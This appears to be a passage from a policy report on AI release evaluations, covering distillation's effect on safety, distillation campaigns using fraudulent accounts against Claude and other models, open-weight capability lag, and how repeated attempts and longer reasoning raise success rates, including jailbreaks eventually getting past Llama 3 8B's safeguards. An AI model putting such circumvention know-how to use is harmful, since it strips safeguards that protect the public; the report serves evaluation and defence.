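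Training a model on a safer model's responses can make it less safe. Zhang and colleagues tried to make three small open-weight models safer by training them on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get past a model's safeguards) in ten languages. In tests on 3,150 other prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1%. Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% before the training to 21.6% after it, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this change could easily be due to chance.

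Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the refusals. About a third were careful, partly helpful replies on sensitive subjects, close to the line between safe and unsafe. When the researchers removed these replies, the damage shrank, and two of the models ended up safer than they had started. The researchers also suspect that the students amplified the teacher's few weaknesses and lost some of their earlier safety training. A company would normally mix refusals with much other data, so its results might be better. But it cannot assume that training a student on the teacher's refusals gives the student the teacher's safeguards.

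The same training made the students worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3-8B fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma-2-2B from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen3-8B from 92.1% to 87.5%. The teacher's own mathematics is an unlikely cause, because the training data were responses to jailbreak prompts. Narrow training may overwrite older skills. It may also push a student to write out its reasoning in another model's style, which the student handles badly. If the change in style is the cause, a little more training on the student's own earlier answers could restore much of the lost ability, and a test right after distillation would underestimate what someone with the weights could get from the model.

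Distillation during pretraining has a better record. Busbridge and colleagues list several model families, including Google's Gemma and Gemini, in which it produced more capable models than ordinary training did. They also note that Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024.

### Clearing a small model on a larger one's results

Google DeepMind relies heavily on tests of other models when it makes release decisions for its Flash models. It checks whether models have reached its Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

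| Model | Date of card | Built on | Cleared on results for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash itself |
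| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Flash was unlikely to reach any of the critical levels because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of them.

By May 2026 the company could no longer say this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the small model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on most agent and coding tasks, including financial analysis, where it scored 57.9% against 43.0%, but did worse on expert questions and abstract puzzles. Google DeepMind now argued that Flash "excels at agents and coding" but was not materially better in the domains its safety framework covers. It ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached that domain's alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical one.

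The company repeated this argument two months later, when the evidence for it was weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model scored 49% on a test of long software projects, against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Machine-learning research is one of the framework's domains, and a 21-point gain in engineering is hard to reconcile with no material increase. Google DeepMind cites assessments that support its conclusion, but the card doesn't include their results for machine-learning research.

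The company then tested the next model directly, and the results suggest the July decision was probably right. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), that model beat 3.6 Flash on nearly every published benchmark but still could not turn separate coding tasks into a complete research project without human help. It stayed below the alert threshold for speeding up AI research.

In the direct test, the model reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons because some of the expert testers got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Its average scores were modest, and it stayed below the critical level. In the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind mentions an alert only for cyber. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 3.6 Flash would have reached the CBRN alert too, because its clearance in that domain relied on Gemini 3.1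 Pro.

OpenAI rates its smaller models separately. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) treats the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna all as High capability in cyber and in biology and chemistry. In the next numbered generation, OpenAI gave the name Sol to a cheaper model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI rates both models Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry, but rates only Astra High in AI self-improvement, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

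A company can fairly safely give a small model the same high risk rating as a larger model in the same family. If the rating is too high, the company adds unnecessary safeguards. Clearing the small model because the larger one was cleared is riskier, since the company may leave out safeguards the small model needs.

### When "less capable than a tested model" is good enough

Suppose a large model has failed many dangerous tasks and passed none. Testers can use those results to clear a small model distilled from it only if the small model is no better at any dangerous task. A lower average score doesn't establish this, because the small model could be worse at history, law and poetry but better at finding software flaws.

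The March 2026 decision comes closest to a sound version of the argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) compares a small model, meant for jobs like translation and classification, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode that uses more inference compute on each answer. Pro in this mode was the company's most capable system at the time, and the company's assessments had shown that the small model was weaker. The margin is wide, so a modest error in measuring either model would probably not change the decision.

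Specialised training removes that margin. Once Flash models had overtaken Pro at coding and agent work, their lower general-knowledge scores were weak evidence about the risk of cyberattacks, so Google DeepMind was right to run new tests for that risk. For the same reason, a small model needs new tests in any dangerous domain that relies on a skill where it has overtaken the larger one.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, so a user can make about four attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra. Suppose Astra succeeds at some task 20% of the time and Sol 8%. Four independent attempts with Sol would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. This comparison assumes that attempts are equally long and that the user can tell when one has worked. Extra attempts can make up for weaker ones here, as they did for small overtrained models, so evaluations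 should compare siblings at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

The tested model also has to be a recent one. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier flagship GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This does not show that OpenAI distilled Sol from Astra, because better data or training methods could have the same effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credits both new models with getting better results from fewer output tokens. Whatever the cause, a "small" model had caught up with a flagship from the previous round, so the label "small" is weak evidence that a model is less capable than the one testers examined.

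Even a perfect comparison of capabilities does not test safeguards. When Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash based on the results for 3.7 Flash, the new model scored 5.4 percentage points worse in automated checks for safety violations in languages other than English. The company called this a slight regression, and its reviewers judged the flagged answers to be overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, then adjusted what they would refuse. If a large model is safe to release only because of its safeguards, the company has to test those safeguards again on the student.

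The comparison can also leave out the teacher, a very large model that a company might train only to produce smaller ones and never sell. Toner notes that companies already use unreleased models for their own work and largely decide which test results to share. A company might compare the student only with a weaker model from the same family that it did release, which may lack skills the student learned from the teacher. Testing the teacher would show which dangerous skills it could have passed on. If the company hasn't done that, it should test the student directly, which costs less than testing a large model because the student is cheaper to run.

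## Distillation by outsiders

Outsiders usually have only the answers that a company's model gives any paying customer, but those are enough to train a student model. Keeping the weights secure therefore does not stop rivals from distilling the model. The rivals' models may lack the original's safeguards, and some rivals publish their weights for anyone to download.

### What passes through the answers

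Toner contrasts this with stealing the model itself. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, and a thief who got them would have everything the model can do. An outsider who collects answers gets only the behaviour that the questions drew out, and still has to build a model and train it on those answers.

Even so, an answer can be worth far more than it costs. A strong model may need a lot of reasoning to solve a hard programming problem, but the solution is a short text, and a weaker model that would rarely have found it can still learn from it. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a former Alibaba engineer says this appeals to Chinese developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

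The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that how much the student gains depends partly on how many answers its developer can get and partly on how much compute is available to train it. The Forum describes distillation in general as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss", but Reuters reports that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

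### Why the safeguards stay behind

Safety training changes a commercial model's weights so that it refuses some requests. Separate software screens requests and answers, and the provider's staff and systems watch accounts for misuse. A student trained on the model's answers does not inherit the filters or the monitoring. It can learn to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and a developer collecting solutions to coding problems will collect very few. Even a student trained on many refusals can end up less safe than before, as happened to the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on o1-mini's responses.

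Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore calls such students unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can keep strong coding skills but little or none of the teacher's safety training. Neither source gives measurements, but one test result fits the warning. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models. The test doesn't show whether distillation caused the missing refusals, because Z.ai could have added its own safety training and may have chosen not to.

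Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, did add a safeguard. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it described measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). So a student model can have safeguards, but they depend on its own developer's choices. If the weights are open, users can remove those safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

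### The documented campaigns

Suspicions go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic published a much more detailed account, accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

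*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That averages roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies this average to each company, which gives only a rough guide because some exchanges will have been much longer than others.

| Company | Exchanges | Implied tokens | Main skills targeted |
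|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122–325 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on a dataset of worked examples totaling 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the extracted tokens, even split three ways, would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude", but a third of the total is 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also very unequal: DeepSeek's would be smaller than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's would be 19 to 51 times its size. These figures cover only what one American company detected, so the true volumes could be much higher.

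These amounts are small by pretraining standards. MiniMax's share is at most about 2% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 8B. Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on MiniMax's entire share would take 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3.25 × 10¹¹, or about 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of the EU's threshold. A developer can also work with far less data. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

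Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Competitors can therefore begin distilling a new model within a day of its release.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

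The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. Later updates to V3 might have used it, but not within the period the agencies give. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of how a particular model was trained, though several companies' own records support the general accusation.

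Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development when US Commerce Department officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, according to an unnamed American official cited by Reuters. They also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had earlier called a White House accusation "pure slander". The officials are right that the technique is common, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. The dispute is mostly about access and permission, which do not affect how dangerous the resulting model is.

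### How much distillation contributes

Toner accepts that Chinese companies gain from distilling American models. In her April 2026 testimony, she argues that distillation lets them speed up or skip some stages of development but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. Distillation mainly supplies training data. It doesn't supply chips, and it reveals little about the unpublished methods that companies use to design and train their models. Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own, and Toner adds that some secrets leak by other routes, such as hacking and staff who change employers.

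American officials make a much stronger claim. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The American official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

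CNAS makes the fullest case that distillation matters a great deal. Developers can use a stronger model's answers at several stages of training, and each improvement makes the next stage more productive. Once one Chinese company has distilled a skill into its own model, others can distill it from that model. The American provider's chips also generate the data, which frees the Chinese developer's scarce chips for other uses. CNAS adds that companies in such a competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if their distillation efforts brought them nothing.

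That last argument shows that distillation is worth its cost, but not that it matters more than these companies' other large expenses, such as chips and researchers. CNAS concedes that nobody can measure distillation's contribution properly. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside analysts have neither the original model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

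CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Science and programming skills may be easier to distil, but Chinese developers may also have put their limited resources into the skills customers pay for, so benchmark scores don't establish how much distillation contributed.

Several of the parties have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the American models and supports export controls on chips. It argues that rapid Chinese progress is no evidence that those controls have failed, because much of the progress came from American models. Moonshot has the opposite interest, and credits the jump in performance of its earlier model Kimi K3 to original architecture, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming 佘宗明, 2026). Both could be partly right, since a better architecture helps a model learn more from any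 data, including another model's answers.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial test of this argument, because Anthropic then tightened its defences and Moonshot still released a clearly better model in October. The release is only weak evidence against the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, since Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier and outsiders don't know how well the new defences worked. She Zongming nevertheless treats it as a direct counterexample to that idea.

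The available evidence better supports Toner's view. But a release decision doesn't depend on what share of Chinese progress comes from distillation, because distillation could account for a small part of a model's overall progress and still account for most of its progress in one dangerous skill. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and agent work, skills a model also needs for a cyberattack.

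### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models allow a rougher measurement that doesn't require knowing how a model was made. An analyst takes an open model's score and looks up when a closed model first reached it. The delay reflects every way open developers catch up, including distillation.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general capability to calculate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

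In cybersecurity the lag is longer. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, the model that built the Firefox exploits. It scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

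The institute's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that this gap has broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. Kimi retained much of its ability to attack networks, however much of its exploit-writing ability Moonshot had removed.

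Distillation does not explain all of this, because open developers can evidently stay close with enough compute, data and skill of their own. The American company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before the start of the campaigns that the US agencies describe, and the model was only 71 days behind at that point. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95.

The lag also depends on what closed companies do. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. If closed companies release better models more often, an open model of a given quality falls further behind, even if its developer distils as much as before. Raschka also points out that closed companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

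The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference could arise because open developers train towards the public tests, or because the private tests measure skills they have neglected. For a dangerous capability, the private figure is probably the better guide, since an attacker's task is unlikely to resemble a published question.

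Providers refuse or filter many cybersecurity requests about attacks, which leaves less for a student model to copy. This may make distillation less effective in cybersecurity and help explain the longer lag there. But the comparison with general capabilities can't isolate the effect of the filters, because the cyber and general figures come from different tests and Barry's figure dates from before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

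### What other models could become

A company deciding whether to release a model normally asks what people could do with it while its safeguards are working. Because of distillation, the company also has to ask what other models could do after training on the model's answers. Even if the safeguards reliably stop customers from getting help with an attack, the model's ordinary coding answers might make another model better at attacks. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in January 2026 that outputs from a safeguarded model can raise the harmful capability of an open-weight model trained on them.

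Companies therefore have to be careful when they combine findings about a model's capabilities with findings about its safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the two, for example, its judgement holds for people using the model through OpenAI. A student isn't bound by those safeguards, so the capability report is a better starting point for judging it, especially the teacher's results with its safeguards switched off. Those results overstate the danger in one respect, because the student will probably learn only some of what the teacher can do.

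A fair way to judge a model's release is to compare what a student model could learn with it on the market and without it. A company couldn't reasonably withhold every model that might teach something dangerous, because that would rule out any good coding model. When several models already on sale have the same skill, releasing one more makes little difference. A model well ahead of its competitors could bring the skill to open-weight models months sooner, so its developer has more reason to limit who can use it at first.

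By the institute's figures, restricting a frontier model's cyber skills still gives software makers four to seven months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Uren (2026) was more sceptical, arguing in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up so far that restricting Anthropic's Mythos no longer mattered much. Even on the institute's figures, a release decision that relies on safeguards should assume they will keep the capability out of general circulation for only about four to seven months.

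The teacher model's developer may also be the first to know that a student model is in development. Anthropic could see which of Claude's skills MiniMax was collecting while MiniMax's new model was still in training. If Anthropic had passed that information to government testers, they would have known what to look for on the day MiniMax released the model.

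## How more inference compute raises a fixed model's success rate

Overtraining and distillation both produce new weights. A user can also get better results from existing weights by spending more compute each time the model works on a task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) separates sequential scaling, which extends a single attempt, from parallel scaling, which adds independent attempts. To extend a single attempt, the model can reason for longer before answering, take more actions, or submit one answer after another. Each method stops helping for different reasons, so a tester who has reached the limit of one may still be far from the model's best result.

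### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning tokens, which the user pays for, let the model break a problem into steps, try a second method and catch its own mistakes. The gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. They added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early and made it answer when it reached the limit.

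| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B | R1's gain per 500 tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 2.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 0.9 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 0.9 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 0.25 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | −0.1 |

One problem is worth 1.7 points on this test, so the levelling-off is much better established than the small decline at the end. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct answer. On one problem, R1-32B had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens but had changed it to 198 by 8,000. The researchers read 80 such cases, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. Their counts of abandoned answers are less reliable, because they report 61 between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens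 but 79 between 12,000 and 16,000, which cannot both be right. On another mathematics test, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 scored 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. Some of that gap may arise because a model writes more when it is already confused, since R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

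Because of overthinking, a test that uses only the longest reasoning can understate what a model can do. Overthinking doesn't make the model safer, because a user can shorten the reasoning. A tester should therefore try several lengths and report the best result. The peak at 12,000 tokens comes from two fairly small models on school mathematics, so it doesn't show where a frontier model stops improving at writing exploits.

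### Longer runs and repeated submissions

An agent can spend extra compute on a longer run, which lets it complete tasks with more steps and recover from errors. The first limit on a run's length is the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Developers extend runs past this limit with compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the run continues from the summary and the last few steps. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allowed three summaries per run, so a run could be up to four times as long as the window.

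If the summary omits a file path or an error message, the rest of the run can fail. The researchers measured this by changing only the model that wrote the agent's summaries. On 200 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the agent's success rate was 49.0% with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best.

The timing of an agent's summaries also affects its success rate. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model solved 38.9% of olympiad-style mathematics problems without summaries, 41.4% when it summarised at fixed intervals, and 45.5% when it first checked whether it was a good moment to summarise. Of the answers that changed between right and wrong with fixed intervals, 40% went from right to wrong. Keeping the whole history does not solve this, because old mistakes left in view mislead the model, a problem known as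 context rot. A tester whose agent software summarises crudely can therefore mistake a weakness of that software for a limit of the model.

In repeated submission, the model submits an answer, then tries again with its earlier work still in context. Feedback can show that an answer was wrong and the search should continue, but without it the model has to judge when it has finished. Either way, the model stops improving when it runs out of new ideas. On four of the five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran without feedback, over 90% of runs ended with the model repeating itself before it reached its token limit. An attacker can often get feedback by running an exploit and seeing whether it works.

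### Independent attempts

A fresh attempt costs as much as the first one, but it frees the model from an idea it was stuck on. Suppose the model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a task on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give it a 63% chance. More attempts can therefore make a model likely to solve a task that it almost never solves in a single attempt, with no change to the model.

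Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that repeated attempts raise a model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

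### Why average accuracy overstates the gain

The formula applies to one task, but testers usually report an average over many. Suppose the model can never solve half of the tasks (p = 0) and solves the other half with p = 0.002. The average is still 0.001, yet 1,000 attempts per task now solve only 43% of the tasks, because attempts at the impossible half always fail. Roberts and colleagues show that putting average accuracy into the formula can overstate the gain from repetition but never understate it.

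The table compares three sets of tasks with the same average success rate. In the last column, the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, with most rates very close to zero and a few well above the average.

| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 0.001 | Half have p = 0, half p = 0.002 | Widely spread success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
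| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 41% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 55% |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in attempts from 100 onward adds roughly 15 points. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a similar pattern from a theoretical model of reasoning, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Brown and colleagues found that averages over many tasks often follow a power law. This puzzled researchers because each further attempt at a single task multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual tasks and traced the power law to how difficulty varies across tasks. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the tasks with p well above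 1/k, and most of those left have p below 1/k. If the share of tasks with a success rate below some small p is proportional to p^b, the unsolved share falls in proportion to (1/k)^b, which is a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the link holds in both directions and found such clusters of very hard tasks in data on mathematics and jailbreaking. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful prompt eventually got past its safeguards, so there was no cluster of very hard cases, and its resistance fell faster than any power law, which is consistent with the theory.

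The smaller the exponent b, the more attempts it takes to reduce the share of unsolved tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates b at 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite attempts, and the last column of the table uses this value. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts. For another model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the exponent was 0.34, so eight times as many attempts would be enough.

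An attacker's chance of success on a single target may stay at zero however many attempts they make, or it may approach certainty within a few hundred. A success curve averaged over a benchmark can't show which will happen.

### What a few failed runs can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a task five times and every run fails. The highest success rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the one at which five straight failures would still happen 5% of the time:

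(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

At 95% confidence, five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and ten in ten with up to 26%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no successes. A model at the upper limit would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if someone repeated the test with the same number of runs.

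McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it. This guards against flukes, which makes sense for comparing generations of models, but the rule would be too lenient for testing dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds one time in ten would get fewer than two successes in five runs 92% of the time, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

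Adding up failures across different tasks doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails all five attempts at each of twenty tasks, those hundred failures limit its average success rate to about 3%, but its success rate on one of the tasks could still be 45%.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute than thousands of runs. They fit a curve to the success rates on all the tasks, including the number of tasks with no successes, and use it to predict pass@k for many more attempts. On artificial data, this was as accurate as extending the pass@k curve directly and used 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. The method predicts results for a set of tasks, but not whether a particular unsolved task is impossible or only very hard. Sometimes the test is at fault, as when Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed one school mathematics problem 10,000 times because the answer key was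 wrong.

### Choosing among the attempts

A model gets credit under pass@k if any attempt is right, but a user has to work out which one. A proof checker does this automatically, as does running an exploit on a test machine. Without such a check, most of the gain can disappear. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on competition mathematics from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected one answer per problem, either the most common or the one a separate scoring model rated highest, the success rate of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

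A majority vote fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and even a million are equivalent to only 3.3. In a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 by voting over eight attempts at each problem, and its best run solved 42. The organisers found that 20 attempts would include at least one right answer for about 45.5 of the problems. Giving the eight attempts different instructions did not reliably help. The negative error correlations that Nitarach reports are not evidence either way, because the estimator used always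 gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the votes.

Polling different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

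*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that no way of choosing among the models' answers can beat the share of problems that at least one model solves. All 67 models in the paper failed the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, over twice the share predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

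### Weak checks and costly failures

Many checks accept some wrong answers. Suppose a user keeps trying until an answer passes a check that accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p and f are both 1%, that chance is about 50%. More compute cannot raise it, because the user stops at the first answer that passes.

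In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied repeated attempts at programming exercises. They accepted any program that passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used.

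The same formula applies when a failure can end the effort. Let f be the chance that a failed break-in alerts the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. With p = 1% and f = 10%, an attacker with unlimited compute succeeds only 9% of the time.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment stateful if earlier actions affect later ones and cannot be undone. An example is a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. By contrast, someone analysing a program on their own computer can reset it as often as they like. The distinction is not fixed, because an attacker may be able to study a live system, build a copy and practise on that.

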